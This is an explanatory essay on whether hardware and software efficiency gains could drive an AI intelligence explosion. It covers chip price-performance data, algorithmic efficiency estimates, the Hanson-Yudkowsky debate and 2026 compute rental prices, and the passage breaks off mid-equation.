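# Hardware and software efficiency gains as drivers of an intelligence explosion, and whether engineers are cheaper than compute

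## What are efficiency gains, and how could they drive an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

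The argument does not specify how much better each machine is than the one before, how long each round takes or what the work costs. These became practical questions once companies began using AI systems to build AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an explosion as a speed-up that compresses years of advances into months or less, and reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that develop them. Efficiency gains increase the amount of research a laboratory can do with its money and chips, and whether a speed-up of that size follows depends largely on that amount.

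### Compute and efficiency

Compute means computing power, measured in either arithmetic operations or the chips that perform them. An AI laboratory uses it in three ways. Training compute goes into making a model. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas, often on small models, before the laboratory uses them in a large training run. Inference compute goes into running the finished model, both to answer customers and to supply AI labour, meaning research and engineering work that AI systems do. Many chips can serve all three purposes, so a laboratory that uses more AI systems for research may have fewer chips left for the experiments those systems propose.

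Efficiency gains come from hardware and from software. Hardware price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar of chips buys. Software efficiency improves when it takes less compute to reach a fixed level of performance. Training efficiency triples if a new method trains a model to the same test score with a third of the operations, and inference efficiency triples if better code lets a trained model give equally good answers with a third of the operations. Researchers measure training and inference efficiency separately because a change can improve one without improving the other.

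Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. If the price of an operation halves and algorithms become three times as efficient, a dollar buys 2 × 3 = 6 times as much effective compute. A laboratory can then reach its old level of performance for a sixth of the money, or spend the same money on a model that would previously have cost six times as much.

Total effective compute grows faster than efficiency gains alone would allow when laboratories also spend more. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, puts the growth in effective compute for AI development at roughly tenfold a year, including the growth that comes from larger budgets.

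Effective compute is also an imperfect measure, because some software advances let a model do things no earlier model could, and it is hard to say how much compute such an advance saves. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how a single measure of software quality should weigh new capabilities against more efficient versions of old ones.

### The feedback loop

The case for an intelligence explosion depends on AI systems taking over enough of the design work that an improvement in AI enlarges the workforce that produces the next improvement. Engineers have used better computers to design better computers for decades without an explosion. People still did much of that work, and better chips did not in themselves increase the number of people doing it.

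Suppose a laboratory has a fixed stock of chips and AI systems that can do everything its research staff can do. It uses some of the chips for inference, running AI researchers that look for better training methods, faster code and better data. If they find a way to halve the compute each of them needs, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If the larger group then doubles training efficiency, the laboratory can use its training chips to make a more capable model, which makes each AI researcher better at the job. The stronger workforce then starts on the next problem. If progress accelerates sharply in this way while the stock of chips stays the same, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

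The AI workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate its size by counting tokens, the short chunks of text that language models read and write. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. With a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of human researchers at the leading companies.

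That estimate assumes that AI systems with expert ability would cost no more to run than current ones, and that all of OpenAI's inference compute would go to research, with none left for customers. But even a small fraction of 20 million would be an enormous research staff, and each doubling of inference efficiency would double it. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at full automation, the current pace of efficiency improvement would multiply the workforce by a hundred within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

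Progress may not accelerate even if the research workforce grows. The easiest improvements tend to come first, so later ones take more work. Economists model the balance between growing effort and rising difficulty with a growth equation, whose key parameter is the returns to research effort. New ideas also need compute for experiments, which does not increase when a laboratory runs more AI researchers on the chips it already has. Some tasks may resist automation and slow down the rest. Large training runs can also take three months or more, regardless of the number of researchers.

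### Why software can move faster than chips

A laboratory that finds a faster way to run its models can copy the new code to all of its machines, but a better chip design helps only after somebody manufactures the new chips and builds and powers the data centres that hold them. Chan and colleagues give this as a main reason to worry about software first, because improved AI systems can be used in further research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually has to wait years for manufacturing and construction.

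The phrase "almost immediately" describes some software gains better than others. A saving in inference compute can take effect as soon as engineers test it, but a new training method helps only after the laboratory has trained a model with it. Post-training, the further training of an existing model, can shorten the wait, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such workarounds can go.

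Hardware still matters to a software explosion, because the stock of chips determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can run when the loop begins. A software improvement applies to every chip it runs on, so a laboratory with a million chips gains more from it than one with a thousand.

### Two meanings of "are engineers cheaper than compute?"

Running AI researchers makes sense only if they are worth what they cost. Asking whether engineers are cheaper than compute can mean two things. It can mean asking whether the inference compute for AI to do an hour of an engineer's work costs less than the engineer's time. It can also mean asking whether a laboratory's next dollar would produce more progress if spent on salaries or on compute.

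The cheapest labour is not always the best use of a laboratory's next dollar. Suppose an AI system can do for $10 of compute what an engineer does in an hour for $200 (the figures are invented). AI labour is far cheaper for that task, but if the laboratory already has more promising ideas than it has chips to test them, adding an engineer or an AI researcher will not help much, and the next dollar should go to compute for experiments. If chips are plentiful but good judgement about what to try is scarce, and the AI systems lack that judgement, hiring one more person who has it may be the best use of the money, even though AI does most other tasks at a twentieth of the price.

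So a fall in the price of AI labour doesn't determine how a laboratory should divide its budget. Outsiders also know too little about how laboratories divide their budgets now. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring standardised reports on AI research, which could include how laboratories split spending between people, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers.

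### The early debate over hardware and software

An older view holds that AI progress depends mainly on hardware, so forecasting AI mostly means forecasting chips. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers' computers do, and predicted that by the 2020s cheap computers would be powerful enough to match the human brain.

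In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how an intelligence explosion might unfold, in blog posts later collected in the 2013 book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson considered whole-brain emulations, computer simulations of particular human brains. He reasoned that an emulation that costs more to run than a person's wages has little direct value, while exclusive rights to one that costs less than most wages would be worth trillions of dollars. He expected the first several orders of magnitude of efficiency gains to come easily and further gains to be hard. He also expected competitors to stay close behind one another, because most progress would consist of many small improvements and information would leak.

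Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, started from the same cost threshold and reached a much more explosive conclusion. Once a project can emulate one of its own engineers for less than it costs to hire one, he argued, it can turn money into research by renting hardware. The supply of experts stops being the limit and the supply of computers takes its place. (James Miller, another guest, expected the first emulation to be wildly expensive.) Shulman's sketch of the process has three quantities:

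- *s*, the researcher-years that have gone into improving emulations;
- *h*, the amount of hardware;
- *e*, the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

Each year the project adds *h* × *e* researcher-years to *s*, and as *s* grows, *e* improves. In Shulman's equation, ten times the hardware makes the same course of events run exactly ten times as fast, whatever the relation between *e* and *s*. The equation therefore doesn't support his view that a tenfold increase in hardware could turn slow improvement into an immediate explosion. Hardware determines how fast events unfold, but whether progress accelerates or peters out depends on how hard the improvements are to find. The equation also leaves out any hardware for experiments.

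Hanson replied that Shulman had the cost wrong, because a firm that uses its own emulation gives up the rent someone else would have paid for it, and the cost is that rent, not just the expense of running the emulation. Shulman answered that a firm with sole knowledge of a cheap design would earn a far higher return on its research spending than anyone else could. Hanson's point also applies to current AI laboratories, because a chip that runs an AI researcher could have served a paying customer or run an experiment, and that forgone use is part of the cost of AI labour.

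Yudkowsky put more weight on AI that rewrites its own methods. He thought this feedback would probably either die out quickly or explode, rather than progress smoothly. He also pointed to sudden gains in hardware. Ancestral human brains grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He based these arguments on evolution and the speed of computers, and doubted that anyone could calculate how events would unfold.

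Shulman and Sandberg challenged the hardware view in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). ("Singularity" was then a common name for runaway technological change.) Sandberg summarised the case in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). He noted that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI, and he suggested that software might be the obstacle. Software progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that people must do one after another, so ten thousand researchers working for one year probably can't match one thousand working for ten.

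Whether hardware or software is the obstacle affects how abrupt the explosion would be. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI appears on the largest machine its makers can afford. There is little spare computing power for more copies, so the explosion can at first go only as fast as new hardware arrives. If software is the limit, chips go on improving for years after they are good enough. When somebody finds the right software, there is already hardware for a great many copies, and the explosion is sudden. Sandberg called this surplus a hardware overhang. AI Impacts defines the term in much the same way in *Hardware overhang*, but the forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* found no consensus on its meaning and advised people to avoid the term or define it whenever they use it.

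Current AI does not fit neatly into either case. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of compute, which resembles the hardware-limited case, but running one copy takes vastly less. Sandberg's summary does not distinguish between these two uses of compute. If the token estimate above is even roughly right, the first AI systems with expert research ability could run as millions of copies at once, despite being very expensive to train.

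Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, framed the dispute as a question about returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He introduced the idea with a nuclear reactor, though he warned that he did not mean to argue by analogy. In a pile of uranium, each neutron leads to an average of *k* new neutrons, and the reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Yudkowsky also used *k* to distinguish three possible futures: a "fizzle" with *k* below 1, in which even very capable AI replaces few skilled workers because people remain cheaper; a "combustion" with *k* slightly above 1, in which economic growth speeds up gradually; and an explosion with *k* far above 1.

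The speed of each round matters as well as its yield. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same *k* and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky's explosion similarly requires that the AI can reinvest its gains quickly, without first building new chip factories. He did not claim to know the value of *k* for AI. He asked researchers to write down explicit curves for the return on investment that historical evidence could contradict.

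## How fast is computing getting cheaper?

Sales data now show how fast chips have improved, but not how much research that took, so they supply only half of the kind of curve Yudkowsky asked for. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, grew by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%) between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years.

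For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the chips sold and divides it by what buyers paid for them:

price-performance = Σ (performance of chip *i* × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip *i* × units sold)

The sums cover 24 chip models, and models that few people buy have little effect on the result. Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number processed, so a chip that does twice as many operations at half the precision has the same performance.

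Price-performance grew unevenly, rising only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubling in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100. Most of the improvement came from new chips replacing old ones. The price of the H100 itself did not fall much, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025 in Epoch AI's figures. Data ending a year earlier would have shown much slower growth.

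Longer comparisons also give different rates. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* says that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, a growth rate of 32% a year. Comparing Nvidia's flagship chips gives a faster rate. After inflation, the GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance. That is 37 times the performance per dollar, or growth of 49% a year over nine years. A range of 30% to 50% a year covers both estimates.

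All these figures use theoretical performance, and real workloads often fall short of it. The quarterly series also excludes the price of the server around the chip. For Google's and Amazon's chips, it uses what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside buyer would pay.

Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years for operations per watt. The newer overview repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. Its example fits the slower rate better. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of 32% a year. Because computation per watt and computation per dollar have risen at almost the same rate, a dollar's worth of chips draws about as much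 power as it used to, and the industry's electricity use grows with its spending.

### More chips and cheaper chips

Total AI compute has grown much faster than price-performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database measures it in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second with an H100's. Chipmakers don't publish exact sales, so most estimates have 90% intervals spanning about a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips are installed three months after they are sold, about 16 million of those would have been running by then.

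Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of further slowing are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which only recently began shipping.

Epoch AI's quarterly price and sales data make it possible to separate the effect of bigger budgets from that of better chips. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025:

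- spending on AI chips rose from about $3.8 billion to $60 billion a quarter, or 16-fold;
- performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold;
- the computing power bought each quarter therefore rose about 40-fold.

Forty-fold growth is a little over five doublings. Spending supplied four of them and better value supplied the rest.

Other data also attribute more of the growth in computing power to higher spending than to cheaper computing. In a set of more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year while their hardware cost doubled each year, so performance per dollar grew 1.25-fold a year. For the largest language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute grows fivefold a year and training costs grow 3.5-fold, so compute per dollar grows about 1.4-fold a year.

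The number of chips bought rises more slowly than spending, because each new model costs more than the last. Google's chips are a recent example of growth in both number and power. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. Their combined computing power doubled because the mix also shifted to stronger models, making the average chip about 20% more powerful. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025 for a scenario about the arrival of very capable AI, projected a similar split over three years, with the number of chips growing 1.65 times a year and their quality 1.35 times a year.

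Chips can keep improving after budgets stop growing. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that speeding up the production of compute from here would require dramatic economic changes. If spending levelled off, the computing power sold each quarter would grow only as fast as price-performance, by a factor of about 1.5 a year instead of 2.5. Cheaper hardware contributes only this factor of 1.5 to the roughly tenfold annual growth in effective compute that Forethought estimated, so the rest has to come from larger budgets and better software.

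### Where the gains come from

**Smaller transistors** let designers fit more circuits on the same area of silicon. Tony Huang, an analyst at the research firm DIGITIMES, estimates that moving from an older 28-nanometre manufacturing process to A16, one of the newest, raises compute density about 80-fold (I-Connect007, *Advanced Packaging Key to AI Chip Performance as Moore’s Law Slows*, 2025). Engineers can keep making such gains as long as they can shrink transistors further, but the pace has slowed, and manufacturers already work close to the scale of individual atoms.

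Advanced packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon and their memory into one unit, raises Huang's figure to about 320-fold. Manufacturers can keep making packages bigger and denser, but a bigger package also contains more silicon and memory, which cost money, so a fourfold gain in density yields less than a fourfold gain in computation per dollar.

Gains from **lower precision** are nearly exhausted. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles the operations a chip can do per second. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and the three halvings from 32 to 4 increase speed about eightfold. Only two more halvings are possible before each number is a single bit, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. The 49% trend excludes gains from precision, so it does not depend on repeating them. A laboratory that moved from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic during those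 years saw its operations per dollar rise faster than 49% a year, but it should not expect that extra gain again.

**Specialised circuits** do the multiplications that neural networks need without much of the other hardware in a general processor. Designers can remove that hardware only once, though narrower specialisation may offer another gain. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) gives the first measured results for Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI built only for inference. On InferenceX, a public benchmark, it ran an open 120-billion-parameter model with more peak throughput per kilowatt and lower delay per token than the commercial systems in the comparison. Friar gives no per-dollar figure. A chip fitted this closely to current models could lose its advantage if the models change.

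**Memory bandwidth and networking** matter most for AI labour. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which can easily take longer than the calculations. Faster memory speeds up this reading, and fast links between chips let engineers split a model across many chips so each reads only part of it. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. By its new index of inference performance, which counts memory and communication as well as arithmetic, the world's capacity to run AI agents is growing 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic.

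So counting operations may understate how quickly the potential AI workforce is growing. But the 4.6-fold figure covers only one year and measures total capacity, not capacity per dollar. Designers can add more and faster memory to each new generation if they can get it.

### Market prices in 2026

The 49% trend covers purchase prices through the end of 2025. In 2026, chip rental prices often rose. Renting an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on 7 September, 22% more than a month earlier, according to figures from the compute-trading platform Ornn reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Chips normally lose value when better ones appear, but companies that could not get enough Blackwell or Rubin chips had turned to the four-year-old H100.

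Published rental prices differ a good deal, as these examples in dollars per chip-hour show (the B200 and B300 are Blackwell chips):

| Date in 2026 | Measure | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Ornn rental price | 3.28 | 4.56 | 6.75 | – |
| Mid-October | Transaction index | 2.74 | – | – | – |
| 12–18 October | Median advertised rate | 3.53 | – | – | – |
| 28 November | Implied rental price | – | – | 9.52 | 10.85 |

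The October figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the November figures from its *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The advertised median for October is based on only 36 listings. Because the measures differ, the table does not establish that the B200's rent rose by 41% between September and November. Contract length also matters. SemiAnalysis, which published *The Great GPU Shortage*, surveys cloud companies and buyers and tracks separate prices for terms from on-demand rental to five years.

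By late 2026, it was unclear whether GPU rental prices were rising or falling. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus "in recent weeks". Yet EconoTimes reported that in the week to 28 November, rents rose for the H100, H200 and B200 and fell only for the B300.

Chip rents can rise while chips improve because rent depends on demand for a chip's work as well as on how much work it can do. Suppose better chips and more factories double the supply of compute in a year, but customers would want four times as much at last year's price. The price per operation then rises until demand matches supply. Each new chip still provides more computation per dollar of manufacturing cost, but the benefit goes to the companies that make and own chips, as higher margins and rents.

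Demand for computing outran supply for much of 2026. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Fortune (2026) explains that AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. Meanwhile, a new chip factory can cost tens of billions of dollars and take several years to build, and manufacturers hesitate to expand because they would bear the loss if demand collapsed.

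On Hanson's argument about forgone rent, higher rents also make AI labour more expensive for a laboratory that owns its chips.

Epoch AI identifies advanced packaging as the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. By late 2025 the bottleneck was probably high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor and the chip's most expensive component. According to Epoch AI, the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic chips. They could still get more logic chips by outbidding phone makers, but they already used most of the packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so further growth had to come from new capacity.

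Memory makers have since moved capacity away from other products, which has raised the prices of phones and computers. According to the market researcher IDC, AI orders and multi-year contracts take up about half of all capacity for the two main kinds of memory chip, and IDC does not expect the shortage to ease until late 2028 (Faisal, 2026, *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*). IDC also forecasts that phone shipments will fall 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027, and that the average price will rise 16.5% in 2027 to $682 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). If the shortage lasts until late 2028, the price of AI compute could stay for two more years well above what chip improvements alone would suggest.

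### What AI has contributed to chip design

Google's AlphaChip is the best-known use of AI in chip design. It arranges the large blocks of circuitry on a chip so that the wires between them are short and uncongested. It learned to do this by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a score for each attempt. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that its layouts took under six hours to produce and were as good as or better than those of human engineers. Google has since used it on several generations of its TPU chips.

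Other chip-design researchers dispute how good AlphaChip is. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues tried to reproduce the method in 2023 and found that simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, often did better. Igor Markov argued the same year that AlphaChip also did worse than human designers and commercial software. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that Cheng's team had skipped the pre-training, in which the system learns from earlier chips, and used far less computing power than the original work.

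Google's continued use of AlphaChip suggests that it is worth having, but doesn't show how much better it is than ordinary design software. Layout is also only one step in designing a chip. The two sides argued about qualities such as wire length, and their dispute doesn't show how much of the 49% annual gain in price-performance came from AI. Jalapeño doesn't show this either. Friar credits its results to developing the model, software, chip, memory and network together, and doesn't claim that AI designed any of them.

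### From a better design to installed chips

Even a much better chip design takes a long time to add to the world's compute. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the AI policy think tank IAPS. A factory then has to make the chip. In its supply estimates, Epoch AI assumes that a chip uses logic production capacity 12 weeks before its sale, and packaging and memory capacity 8 weeks before. Installation might take another three months. The whole process, from the start of design to a working chip, therefore takes about 18 months if the factory and the data centre already exist. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

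AI could shorten some of these steps more easily than others. If AI designers did a year's work in a week, roughly six months of manufacturing and installation would remain. A design that needs a new production technique takes longer, because the factory has to adopt the technique first. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that adopting the technique and printing a stock of new chips would take many months.

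A new chip also starts as a small share of purchases. Blackwell chips made up 20% of spending in Epoch AI's data in the last quarter of 2024, 60% two quarters later and 79% by the end of 2025. The installed stock also shifted quickly to newer chips, because sales were growing so fast that the last two years' shipments made up most of it. If sales stopped growing, older chips would make up more of the stock, and each new design would take longer to raise the average.

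## How fast are AI algorithms getting more efficient?

Better software runs on chips a laboratory already owns, so it can take effect without the wait of 18 months or so for a new chip design. Published estimates of how fast software efficiency grows range from about 9% a year to tenfold a year or more. The estimates differ partly because of statistical noise and partly because researchers have used the same name for different quantities.

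### Measuring software efficiency

Researchers compare the compute needed to reach the same test score at two dates. If it took C₀ operations at the start and C₁ operations later, then

efficiency gain = C₀ ÷ C₁

C is the number of operations used to train the model or, for inference efficiency, the number the trained model uses to take the test. Companies rarely publish inference figures, so researchers usually start from the price of running the model and try to remove the effects of changes in hardware costs and profit margins.

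Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by Anson Ho, describes two ways to estimate the trend in algorithmic efficiency from existing models. One is to pick models with about the same score, plot their training compute against their release dates and fit a line. Few models have matching scores, so the slope can be far off. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extending that fivefold monthly gain over a year gives 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 240 million-fold. The other way is to fit an equation that relates performance to compute and date across many models at once. This uses more of the data, but the estimated rate will be wrong if the equation is.

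Researchers can also train old and new designs side by side. This gives a much cleaner comparison, but outsiders can afford it only for small models.

Estimates can also count the same gain twice, because effective compute multiplies software efficiency by physical compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, gives an example. A laboratory runs its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed. When it buys more chips, difficulty connecting them all lowers the figure to 40%, until engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers have made training 1.5 times as fast, but anyone who assumed that the new chips would run at 60% has already counted that gain as extra hardware. The post suggests that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, may have double counted in this way when he guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was worth about fourfold a year.

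### Estimates of training efficiency

Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

Later researchers found faster rates. Tadepalli (2026) compares several of them in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halves every 9 months (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 months). That is a 2.5-fold efficiency gain per year, with a range of 1.4-fold to 8-fold.

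For language models, the usual reference is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation that predicts a model's performance from its size, amount of training data and date. The training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), an efficiency gain of 2.7-fold a year and about 22,000-fold over roughly ten years. A later calculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

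Their equation assumes that every lab has equally good software at any given time. Some labs clearly have better algorithms and data than others, and Parker Whitfill has argued that ignoring this could bias the estimate in either direction. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, accepts that the true growth rate might be up to nine times lower and calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

Newer estimates tend to be higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues combined many benchmarks into a single capability scale to compare models that had never taken the same tests. Their main method gives sixfold a year, with intervals for different model families ranging from twofold to 50-fold. Two other methods on the same scale give 10-fold and 20-fold. Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate, from lines drawn through models of similar ability, has a median of 16-fold. Also in 2025,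 Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated a little over threefold, with a 95% interval from about twofold to 40-fold.

These figures mostly describe pre-training, the main stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. Much recent progress has come from post-training, but laboratories publish little about the compute they use for it. Ho tries to allow for post-training and guesses that software efficiency in training grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold. Growth that fast would account for all of the tenfold annual growth in effective compute that Forethought estimated, leaving no contribution from bigger budgets or better chips.

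Distillation is another reason to doubt the highest figures. It trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and researchers normally count only the small model's training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. That saving is available only to someone who already has the larger model, and it doesn't help a laboratory train a better large model.

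Actual training costs give a more modest rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and that Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, which costs $73 to train, now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. The post attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to code that makes better use of the chips and 8 to better data. This split is guesswork, but if the hardware factor is about right, software improvements cut the cost 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

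### The falling price of a fixed capability

The number of AI researchers a laboratory can run on its chips depends on inference efficiency. Evidence on this efficiency is newer and comes mainly from prices.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, worked out what it cost to run whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They took the lowest available token prices from archived web pages and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used. For each benchmark they then fitted

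log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores bunch together. β₂ measures how fast the price changes for models with the same score.

These estimates include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The price of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, it fell 4.7-fold a year, but that estimate is based on 13 price points and its 90% interval includes the possibility that prices rose.

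These price falls partly reflect cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. To reduce the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so competition should keep their prices near cost. The GPQA price of these models fell 4.6-fold a year. After allowing for a 30% annual fall in hardware costs, better software accounts for a 4.6 × 0.7 = 3.2-fold fall a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). Using Epoch AI's newer figure of 49% annual growth in chip performance per dollar gives almost the same result, 4.6 ÷ 1.49 = 3.1-fold.

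The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues include every open-weight model in their data, the 3.2-fold annual improvement on GPQA disappears, and the hardware-adjusted price rises slightly. They suggest that many developers were aiming at something else, such as speed. Leaving those models out is reasonable, since a laboratory would run its AI researchers on the best software it has, but the 3.2-fold rate is then based on 35 price points from less than two years.

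In 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found much steeper price falls, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark and score. They tracked the price per token and did not remove the effect of hardware gains. Newer models often write many more tokens per answer, so the cost of an answer falls more slowly than the price of a token. Epoch's data also started earlier, when prices may have been falling unusually fast, and covered far fewer models for each benchmark.

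Both groups found that prices fall fastest for the most demanding work. In *The Price of Progress*, the price of reaching the highest band of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest band. Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. If AI systems that do research follow the same pattern, the first ones able to replace an expert could be expensive to run and then become cheap within a year or two.

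Prices for some models have kept falling in 2026. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that its model Terra matches GPT-5.5's benchmark scores at half the cost because of improvements in both the models and the systems that run them. A day later, OpenAI cut Terra's price by 20% and that of Luna, a cheaper model, by 80% (Willison, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). A cut that large on a model already on sale could reflect cheaper inference, a smaller margin or both, and outsiders can't tell which from the price.

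Some gains in inference efficiency also require more training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes that distillation explains most of the threefold annual gain in inference efficiency: as the biggest models improve, so do the small models distilled from them. Developers can also train a small model on far more data than would be efficient if they were minimizing training compute alone. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson have estimated that increasing training compute by one or two orders of magnitude can reduce inference compute by about one. Reasoning models instead need less training compute to reach a given score but more inference compute for each answer.

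The 3.2-fold rate comes from a period when training compute was growing quickly. If a laboratory could no longer train bigger models to distil from, its inference efficiency might grow more slowly too.

### Gains that grow with scale

The same problem affects training efficiency, where researchers have measured it more directly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find which innovations had produced the 22,000-fold gain in language models. They took a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and changed its components back to older versions one at a time. Most of the newer components saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from the Transformer itself, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the older LSTM design, but testing all the changes together showed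 only a 7.9-fold improvement.

They then included published estimates for three improvements they had not tested: twofold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token; threefold for better data; and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total came to about 76-fold, roughly 290 times too small.

Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they compared designs at different scales. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of up to 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and measured the loss, or error in predicting the next token. For each design they fitted

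loss − 1.9 = A × C<sup>−α</sup>

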